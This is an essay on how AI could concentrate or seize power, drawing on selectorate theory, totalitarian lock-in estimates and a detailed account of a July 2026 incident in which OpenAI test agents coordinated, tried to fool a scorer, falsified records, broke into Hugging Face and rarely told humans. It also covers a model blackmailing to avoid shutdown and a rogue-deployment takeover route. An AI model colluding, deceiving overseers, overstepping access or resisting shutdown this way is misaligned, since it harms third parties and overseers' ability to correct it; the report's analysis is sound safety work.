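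Arendt made an exception for robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a button destroy anyone he liked. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she quoted a forecast that robots would replace human soldiers "within a very few years". The forecast was wrong about the date, but the exception still applies.

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, describes a ruler's dependence more exactly. The selectorate is everyone who has some potential say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Let S be the size of the selectorate and W the size of the coalition. A supporter who helps a challenger take over can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, and the chance of getting one is roughly

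W/S.

Suppose a dictator needs 500 officers and officials, drawn from a party of a million. A supporter who changes sides has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being among the next 500, which is a good reason to stay loyal. The dictator can also afford to make each of the 500 rich. A democratic leader who needs millions of votes can't, and has to offer things that benefit nearly everyone, such as roads and working courts. But W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, is never zero, even in the narrowest dictatorship.

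The people a ruler needs are also best placed to remove him. For example, an army strong enough to crush a revolt could also stage a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which studies how civilians could lose control of a state that relies on AI, draws on Milan Svolik's research into why rulers both need and fear their armed forces. A common precaution is counterbalancing, or dividing the armed forces into rival units so that none can seize power alone.

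People can easily exaggerate how much a dictator depends on everyone else. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the threat of revolution restrains dictators far less than the economist Ludwig von Mises believed. Mises thought that dictators had to follow public opinion or face a revolution. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep power. The main purpose of the brutality, he argues, was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. An AI system that had no use for willing servants would not need that part of the brutality, but it might also have less reason to keep people alive.

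### What changes when machines do the work

**Coercion.** Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov talked his submarine's captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the case to show how much can depend on having time to argue. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for such disobedience, and suggests that countries might be wise to insist that even their enemies keep humans in control.

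A simple calculation shows what a ruler gains from machines, and what new risk they bring. Suppose a regime orders 20 army units to fire on a crowd, and each commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Now suppose that copies of one AI model command the units, and that the model has a 10% chance of refusing such an order. If the copies all decide alike, there is a 90% chance that every unit obeys and a 10% chance that every unit refuses. With human commanders, at least half would refuse together in fewer than one in 100,000 such cases. AI command therefore makes it less likely that a few refusals will save the crowd, but more likely that the regime will lose its whole army at once.

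**Surveillance.** Informers are expensive and may lie, change sides or feel sorry for their neighbours. AI systems could cheaply read every message and listen to every call. Much of the effect would come from people expecting to be watched. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) refers to Michel Foucault's analysis of the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Similarly, people may stay away from a protest if they think they are likely to be caught, so better surveillance reduces the force a regime has to use.

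**Administration.** Someone has to collect taxes, issue permits and decide who gets a flat. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reviews work by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who identify three tools that help autocrats survive: co-optation (giving potential opponents a stake in the regime), repression and legitimation. A regime with AI officials would have fewer people to co-opt, but it would still benefit from seeming legitimate, because a government needs less force when people think it has the right to rule.

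An AI system has no party, dynasty or election victory to appeal to, but it could leave human officials in place. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials who still sign every decision while the computer systems they rely on determine which policies are possible. Citizens might obey a minister for years without realising that the minister could no longer choose anything. If they found out, their response would depend largely on what they expected one another to do. Naunihal Singh's research on coups, which the same paper discusses, treats them as coordination problems in which armed units are more likely to comply with whoever appears to be in control and likely to win support. An AI system that controlled broadcasting might therefore need to persuade people that it had won while the outcome was still undecided.

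An AI regime would need electricity, computer chips, spare parts and well-maintained buildings. People still do most of the physical work behind these things, so the regime would soon break down if miners, electricians and chip-factory workers all stopped working. Until robots can do that work, any AI system that seized power would have to keep many people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an advanced AI system would at first act in the physical world through humans or simple remote-controlled robots.

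This dependence gives people leverage, but it would also put an AI system in the Goldilocks zone, where it would have a reason to control them. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their security services, which has kept those states at least loosely tied to human needs. If machines could do both the policing and the production, that tie could disappear even if no AI system had seized power.

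### Whether a machine can be loyal

The legal scholar Scott Veitch thinks AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states govern people through threats and appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that neither method works on autonomous AI agents. The police can't imprison an agent or frighten it into confessing, and it can copy itself or move abroad very quickly. An agent can imitate devotion to the Party, but Veitch argues that this won't be loyalty in the human sense.

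The point about threats is too strong, because a state can delete or retrain an AI agent if it can find all the copies. At least one model has acted as if that mattered, when it resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Rulers may not need human loyalty either. A dictator wants a guard who will obey even when someone offers a bribe, and a machine that did so reliably would be more useful than a loyal person who might later change sides.

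But nobody can yet build such a guard with confidence. Veitch expects autonomous systems to develop in ways that authoritarian governments can't predict or align with their values. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit ban, which would worry a dictator who relied on such a model for protection.

A ruler who replaces generals with machines may also remain dependent on others. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI makes the state more capable but leaves its leader reliant on AI agents and the companies that provide them. The leader could divide the work among rival systems, as dictators divide their armies, but this helps only if no single coalition of systems can block every way of regaining control. For example, a president might plan to stop the machines by cutting their power, cancelling their passwords or sending in troops. If one group of systems runs the electricity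 grid, the password server and the troops' vehicles, it can block all three.

An AI ruler, like a human one, would have to delegate. It could delegate to copies of itself, which would start with the same weights and perhaps the same goals. How well they cooperated would depend partly on what those goals were. Copies that all wanted more digits of pi calculated could work together, because a digit found by one would satisfy them all. If each copy's goal were its own survival, they might compete for the same computers. Copies would also collect different memories and instructions, so even a regime that started free of bribery and ambition might later split into factions.

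### Helpers, dupes and careless deployers

A sceptic might say that no order could arise without human direction, because someone has to build the system and give it access, and others have to carry out its instructions. The Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) warns that too much attention to AI's stand-alone risks distracts from the question of who controls its development and use. It cites the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, who calls it "moral outsourcing" when people blame an algorithm for harm done by a product they built.

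This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but people can be responsible for an outcome without directing it. Imagine an AI system takes over a country's largest port and uses it to decide which towns get food. A harbour official sold it passwords, knowing roughly what it planned. An engineer installed a program for it because she was fooled by an email forged in her manager's name. Months earlier, the port company had given it control of every crane, with no way to take it back. The official and the company deserve blame, and the engineer may deserve a little. But none of them chose the order that followed or can end it. Clerks and informers similarly help human dictators without being in charge.

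The official is the hardest case to classify. If he wanted the system to control the food supply and steered it toward that, this is ordered harm, and the claim about AI acting without human direction doesn't cover it. We can ask what the system would have done if he had wanted something else. He helped to direct it if it would have changed its plan to suit him, but he was a replaceable assistant if it would have bribed a different official instead.

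An AI system might have little trouble recruiting human helpers. Arendt argued that ordinary people could commit terrible acts by following instructions without question, as she thought Adolf Eichmann had done in organising the Holocaust. The Carnegie Council article suggests that AI already encourages this kind of obedience, because it can state falsehoods with great confidence. But needing helpers is a weakness in any plan. If 20 people know about a plan and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 12%. Deceiving helpers reduces this risk, since people can't report a plan they don't know about, but investigators might discover any of the deceptions.

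### Seizure by AI and seizure by people using AI

A human dictator and an AI ruler could use many of the same machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. Someone who uses AI to seize power may start with a great advantage, such as a public office, a company or command of an army. An AI system would have to gain that kind of access without alarming the people who could still switch it off. But a human usurper wants to go on living in the country afterwards, and so has some interest in clean air, food and a functioning society. An AI ruler would need electricity but might be indifferent to the rest.

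Alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely but can make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task. A person who wanted to take over a country with AGI would need it to follow a complicated plan through many steps. An aligned AGI would do this more dependably than one with its own goals, which might abandon the plan halfway.

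The kind of alignment would affect how much more dependable AI systems are. With static alignment, a system's goals match a person's current goals, while with dynamic alignment they continue to match as that person's goals change. Suppose a general spends three years preparing a coup and changes the plan every few months. A statically aligned system might still be working on the first version, while a dynamically aligned one would adapt each time. Dynamic alignment therefore gives better protection against an AI takeover, but it also allows longer and more sophisticated misuse.

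The tradeoff is not logically necessary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would not serve one group at the expense of the rest. An AGI that firmly intended to resist misuse might also succeed, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But they worry that people with access to a model can often undo its safety training with a small amount of further training, and that many customers don't want an assistant that resists them. Some safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside, but people could also redirect such a system to a bad purpose. Partial alignment could even produce a system that is obedient enough to misuse but not aligned enough to trust.

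Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Misuse depends on who has access to AGI, what they want and who is watching them. If a system is powerful enough to overcome any human opposition, no social arrangement will stop it after its release. This is true by definition, but only of a system that already has that much power. A system that still needed electricity workers, helpers and official signatures would face many of the same checks as a human usurper. Some measures should reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. Other measures may involve a tradeoff. Publishing a model's weights lets more people misuse it, while keeping them secret may concentrate power in a few hands.

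A single seizure of power could also involve both. Suppose a president uses AI systems to cancel elections, puts them in charge of the police and then finds that they no longer follow orders. The harm began at the president's direction, but the president didn't choose the social order that lasts. Citizens may find it hard to tell when the president lost control.

### How an order could become locked in

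Past totalitarian regimes did not last long by historical standards. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. North Korea's Kim dynasty has been in power far longer, but still for less than a century. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a study for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare identifies three forces that brought such regimes down: competition from other countries, resistance at home, and the problem of succession.

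Caplan regards succession as the main reason totalitarian rule loosens. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed controls in China after Mao's. In his summary of the argument in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), Caplan says totalitarian states face a dilemma as long as freer countries exist. They fall dangerously behind if they isolate their future leaders from those countries, but otherwise those leaders learn that other people live better and may lose their belief in the system.

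AI could weaken all three forces. Military AI might defeat foreign rivals, and surveillance might reveal a resistance movement before it had a hundred members. A dictator could leave power to an AI system instead of a son or a party committee. The system wouldn't die, and Clare suggests that it could preserve its goals by making many copies of itself, moving to new hardware as the old hardware wore out, and using digital error correction.

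Error correction works by storing information more than once. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of an AI system's weights, and each copy of a given binary digit has an independent probability p of being wrong when the copies are compared. The majority will be wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 1%, this probability is about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100,000. No human dynasty has been able to check an heir against the founder in this way.

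But the order also depends on how the system behaves, which can change even when its weights are copied exactly. The key-collecting agent went wrong without any change in its weights. An AI ruler could likewise keep the same weights for 200 years and start behaving differently because the world around it had changed.

An AI ruler would also face a version of Caplan's dilemma. Rivals with newer AI systems would overtake it if it never changed, but each round of retraining to keep up might alter its goals. It could test every new version before handing over power, but people already find it hard to tell whether a model is well behaved or merely recognises a test. An AI ruler might have the same difficulty with its successors, which could lead to a struggle for power between versions.

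A world government would remove most of the pressure to change. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that a global regime would have no rival to overthrow it and no freer country to set an example. Caplan, whom Clare quotes, put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall in that time, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. These are informed guesses about human governments, but the argument about rivals also applies to an AI-led order. Several competing AI-led states would have to keep changing, and they might seek human allies against one another.

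Even without rivals, an AI-led order could collapse if the systems split into factions, an essential factory failed, or people found a weakness that every copy shared. To be permanent, the order would have to keep solving such problems indefinitely, and a single success by its opponents might be enough to end it.

### Clare's estimate and what changes without a human leader

In 2024 Clare made a rough estimate of the chance that a totalitarian regime would use AI to rule in perpetuity. He put the chance that someone would invent an AI system that gave its controller a decisive advantage at 10%. The chance that a totalitarian state would have it first, or that the first state to have it would become totalitarian, was 3%, and the chance that this state could then entrench itself for ever was 1%. The result was

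10% × 3% × 1% = 0.003%,

or about 1 in 30,000.

David Althaus, a researcher who has written about malevolent leaders, thought the figure was too narrow a measure of the danger. He agreed that one regime was very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but he thought a totalitarian or fanatical regime was much more likely to control a significant part of it, with a chance perhaps above 1%. Clare had argued that most countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. Autocracies might account for 20–25% of the world economy today, and a coalition of them could keep a similar share of the future without conquering anyone else.

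80,000 Hours has since updated the article in response to feedback. Its numbers now imply a risk of about 0.3%, or 1 in 330, over roughly the next century, which is about a hundred times the original figure. The article also discusses a totalitarian government that permanently entrenches itself in a single large country, which is closer to Althaus's concern. Clare remains very unsure of all the numbers, and the size of the revision is another reason to give them little weight.

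| Step | First estimate | Current estimate | What changes if no human leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10%: AI gives its controller a decisive advantage | 25%: entrenchment becomes technically possible | AI must also be able to run the order without a human in charge |
| Attempt | 3%: the advantage goes to a totalitarian state | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench its rule | An AI system must have a goal that ruling would serve, and must act on it |
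| Success | 1%: the state entrenches itself for ever | 5%: the attempt defeats all rivals | There is no ageing leader to replace, but opponents may be more united |

The second step changes most. History contains plenty of people who tried to become dictators, so a forecaster has something to count. No AI system has tried to rule a country, and the evidence about whether one would is indirect. To see how much this matters, suppose we keep the current figures for technology and success and let a be the chance that an AI system makes the attempt. The overall risk is then

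25% × a × 5% = 1.25% × a.

The risk is 1 in 4,000 if a is 2% and 1 in 160 if a is 50%. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of 25, if one is convinced by Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking and the other by Bostrom's argument.

The other two figures would probably change as well. The first would be lower because a system able to govern without a human leader would need more advanced technology than a dictator's assistant. The third could rise or fall. An AI ruler would not have to share power with ambitious generals, but autocracies that would tolerate a foreign dictator might unite against a machine. The steps also depend on one another, since a system is more likely to make an attempt when it expects to succeed.

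Clare's estimates are also for a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely, which is a much rarer outcome than a destructive order. A destructive order only has to be durable, which means it would have to survive opposition for decades but wouldn't need to preserve its goals forever.

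## How AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

A coalition of AI systems that wanted power would need ways to share out work and settle disputes. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents developed ways to do both while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The fullest account comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Two of its researchers investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research.

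### Impossible tasks and a shared channel

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them work for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

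Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, because the weakness wasn't serious enough to expose the flag. In its own report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were therefore about

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. They were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

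All the agents could download software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents using the store, so it left a note there asking them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning that they had "found other agents".

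The agents had probably learned during training to look for a shared board. In May, one agent in training couldn't get a protein database and left a note asking others for the file, and more agents then began leaving notes. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, but it found that training had sometimes also rewarded them for using improvised channels. The company wiped the store's contents on 6 July, so the agents had to build a new board two days later. The protein case also suggests that agents can improvise such channels outside hacking tests.

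### From one note to hundreds of assignments

Within an hour of the first note, an agent suggested how to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that the method worked. The agents could have submitted their answers and finished, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

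Because of this mistake, agents with different tasks would all benefit from the same way of fooling the scorer. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. The founder gave PHASEONE[big] a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] started dividing up the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that began with PHASEONE[big].

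That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but it is not a dictatorship. The agent's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later, as other coordinators became busier. PHASEONE10841 had chosen it as a successor, but no human had put it in charge. Plenty of time, its predecessor's notes and a plan seem to have been enough for it to gain this influence.

Cooperation also let the agents learn things that none could have learned alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer at work. Several agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped. About half a dozen others helped one of these agents prepare its attempt, which revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Many agents also tried to make their own records look more innocent, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications.

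### Rules, mailboxes and quarrels

Some customs spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. A few hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, set up its own mailbox because the main message list had become too long, and this one received messages. Other agents then set up their own, and at least one wrote in its reasoning that it was copying the custom.

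The agents also developed rules for shared property. A file could have an owner, and agents used "HOLD" to tell others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a plan. In one case, an important file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left the file in its care.

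The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Somebody overwrote another agent's work despite a HOLD. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages, but one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

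METR's investigators were at first unsure whether the agents' talk of owners and vetoes had any effect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, said on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that it might have been a kind of play-acting. They changed their minds after tracing individual projects from one agent to the next and seeing that agents mostly obeyed the holds and vetoes.

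### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] often made a long-running agent the recruiter, who looked for agents with little budget left. In an early case, one agent urged another to try something that might crash it permanently. The second agent volunteered, announced the experiment and was never heard from again. The others warned everyone not to repeat it.

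Recruiters also approached agents that considered themselves "poisoned". They had already seen the flag that the group had worked out, and thought the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did. One of them, KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. Another agent replied that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, that the results would save hundreds, and that it should "please honor commit". KAM1196A noted that its "gut" was against wasting the remaining budget but that keeping its promise was fairer, and decided to go ahead. METR did not confirm whether it took part.

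This may sound heroic, but we should ask how much the volunteers thought they were giving up. Let p be an agent's chance of passing if it keeps to its own work, and r the chance that the experiment ruins its attempt. The cost to the agent is then

p × r.

A poisoned agent might put p at 2% and r at 90%, so volunteering would lower its chance of passing by only 1.8 percentage points. An agent with p at 90% and r at 20% would lose 18 points. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer was in roughly the second position, with over 90% confidence in the answer it already had. It cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting.

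Cotra thinks the agents would accept a loss if it greatly helped the others, but not if it helped them only a little. They were clearly not selfish, since most shared their discoveries freely and METR noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work. But many of the sacrifices came from agents that expected to fail anyway, so these are weaker evidence of devotion to the group than the word "sacrifice" suggests.

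### How the attack began

The agents had only a minor interest in Hugging Face at first. PHASEONE10841 had noticed a private dataset there that might show how scorers worked, and it asked whether anyone had a password. On 10 July another agent found working credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

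METR had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get credentials or computers the group could use | 66 |
| To see what might turn up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
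| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, so the smaller differences may mean little. But only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment, and PHASEONE[big], the most prominent coordinator until then, did not lead the attack. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared the newcomers to people who come across a riot and decide to tip over a bus, and Cotra partly agreed. Later, new coordinators began organising the agents by telling them which part of the attack to work on and when to wait.

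The agents generally knew that the attack was not part of their task. One acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People make the same excuse, and it becomes easier to make as more of them join in.

### A refusal, a veto and nobody told

METR describes one agent that refused to take part at all, after it saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data and concluded that this was wrong. A second agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen credentials.

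One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask politely for access to some private data, and it asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the plan because the email would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected was the same one that had found the credentials and the way into the servers. It could recognise an ethical limit and enforce it on others, but it did not apply such a limit to the break-in.

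Agents almost never considered telling a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six that did, and none went through with it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job. One wrote that there was "No user" to notify, although the agents had internet access by then and could have emailed someone. A few raised their concerns with the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

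Patel admitted that he had expected any such conspiracy to collapse as soon as one AI reported it. This would be a reasonable expectation if the agents made up their minds independently. If each of 1,200 agents had even a 0.5% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none did would be

0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

Either the chance for each agent was much lower than that, or their decisions were closely linked. Both are plausible, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model with the same kind of task. If copies of one model commanded an army, they might all refuse an order, and for the same reason a thousand copies might all fail to report a crime.

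### What the investigators could check

The record of the board itself is good, and METR could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages picked at random. The agents' motives are less certain. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

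OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the removals it points out. It did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also could not experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

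### Was the group itself an agent?

The board partly met List's conditions for group agency. Its agents shared a picture of the situation and corrected it when they found mistakes. For example, when one agent wrongly predicted their computers' next restart, others quickly pointed out the error. Most agents also shared the goal of finding a way to pass impossible tasks, and hundreds changed course when a better opportunity appeared.

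But a thousand people trying to get out of a burning theatre also share an aim, exchange information and rush towards a newly opened door, and we can explain their behaviour without supposing that the crowd wants anything. The agents had no procedure for deciding what the whole board would do, and copies of one model would often act alike without such a procedure. Patel said that a population like this is "like one guy, really". If so, it might look like a group agent when it is just 1,200 agents with the same habits.

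The risky experiments are better evidence, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer. Their value is limited, though, since so many volunteers expected to fail. The evidence is stronger for the small teams than for the board as a whole. The team that replaced its missing file had a plan, a rule about who could act, and a way to carry on without the agent in charge. The test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose would involve changing the agents' circumstances and seeing whether the whole board still behaved like a single agent. Someone could, for instance, tell half the agents that the scorer didn't check their records, but nobody can now run this test with the original model.

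### A short-lived order among agents

In about four days, the agents created much of what a social order needs: leaders, specialised jobs, property rules, a way to prove identity, and an expectation that members would make sacrifices. No human designed these arrangements, so the case shows that agents can organise on a large scale without human direction. In the attack, the agents chose harmful means to pursue an acceptable goal that OpenAI had set. Their concern for "the collective" is closer to an unassigned goal, although training in teamwork probably encouraged it.

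The agents governed only one another. They stole data from a company but did not try to make any person obey them, and in the transcripts they hardly thought about humans. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was one of the most comforting facts about the incident, but that it might not last. The same models also work as chatbots and understand people well. Cotra thinks that if the paper on ExploitGym had said humans would check the results, the agents could easily have started an equally ambitious project to deceive humans.

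Their aims did not extend far beyond the test either. Two-thirds of the agents in the table aimed to get credentials or computers that the group could share, as instrumental convergence predicts, but mainly in order to pass the test. Each agent had a fixed task and budget, and as far as the investigators could tell, none could start new agents. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

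Later agents used some of what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found earlier agents' keys and code and used them to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that these agents had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes the events as a handover to later generations, but in OpenAI's account the newcomers came across the material by themselves. That may be more worrying, because a group's work can then continue without any plan to pass it on. METR also found that later agents had rediscovered the board and adopted the custom of signing messages. Human institutions last in a similar way, when new members find the records and carry on. These agents had little time to do so, because an alert led OpenAI to stop the test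 within about a day.

### How near it came to a takeover

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was measuring from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or look up an answer. The July incident involved far more agents, and they were far more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive.

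Cotra fears that another jump of that size would lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, copies that run inside an AI company without its knowledge. These copies could interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit each new model. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of the company and of future AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on these systems so heavily that the agents could take power. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months.

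The six months applied only to the rogue deployment, as one commenter on the post pointed out, but some readers thought they applied to a takeover. Another commenter listed possible takeover methods, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and a coup by robots, and doubted that most would be available so soon. A third questioned the idea of "rogue agency" and suggested that the agents had just been trying very hard to finish their task. This is largely true of the agents' motives, but the break-in at Hugging Face would have been the same whatever they were.

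OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its later tests, models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, but AI companies will go on testing and training models without those protections. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security firm Recorded Future also argues that OpenAI drew the wrong lesson. It emphasises how people managed the agents and warns against inflated claims about AI. OpenAI's own account gives this view some support, since staff traced suspicious activity on 27 June to agents that were using an improvised message board, and decided that the test didn't need to stop.

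Others in the industry were more alarmed. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that AI systems are better than humans at coordinating and much faster. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, said no company had a robust solution and that the right response was to act as if the incident had happened at Anthropic. Patel doubted that a rogue deployment had already occurred at OpenAI, but thought the public evidence did not rule it out.

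Cotra's "50%" is a judgement of how far the agents had come, not a probability, and it depends on what we measure. The July agents had come a long way in cooperating and in pursuing a forbidden plan. They had made almost no progress towards running a police force, keeping power stations working or persuading a population to obey. Cotra's route avoids most of that work, because people would already have given those jobs to AI systems that the agents could capture. If a company's models help to run ministries, banks and armies, whoever secretly controls the models gains much of the power of those institutions at once. But if people still do those jobs, the agents would have to take over the country even after gaining control of a very valuable company.

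## What experiments with societies of AI agents have produced

The agents of July 2026 had about four days together, and all were trying to pass the same kind of test. Other researchers have deliberately placed AI agents in simulated societies with property and with laws that the agents can change. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most elaborate of these experiments at the company Emergence AI and describe it in *Emergence World*.

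### Five towns with the same laws

The researchers ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The town had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents had more than 120 tools for moving, talking, writing, paying one another and voting, and they kept memories, diaries and records of their relationships. The ten characters were the same in every town, and only the language models behind them differed. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

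Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Proposals could amend the constitution, move credits, create an agent or remove one, and they passed if 70% of the agents supported them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but nothing enforced them. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that a report had no effect.

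| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within about four days | 183 | Few proposals; accounts of the approval rate differ |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | None, although agents made proposals |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | The most of any town, with approval around 55% or somewhat higher |

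The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which gives 352 crimes for the mixed town. However, the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference.

In the Claude town, the agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. They cast only about seven votes against proposals in 15 days, even though they had been instructed to weigh the pros and cons and not approve everything.

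The 98% may exaggerate how far they agreed. An author's support counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six other agents backed it. The average number of votes per proposal was

332/58 ≈ 5.7.

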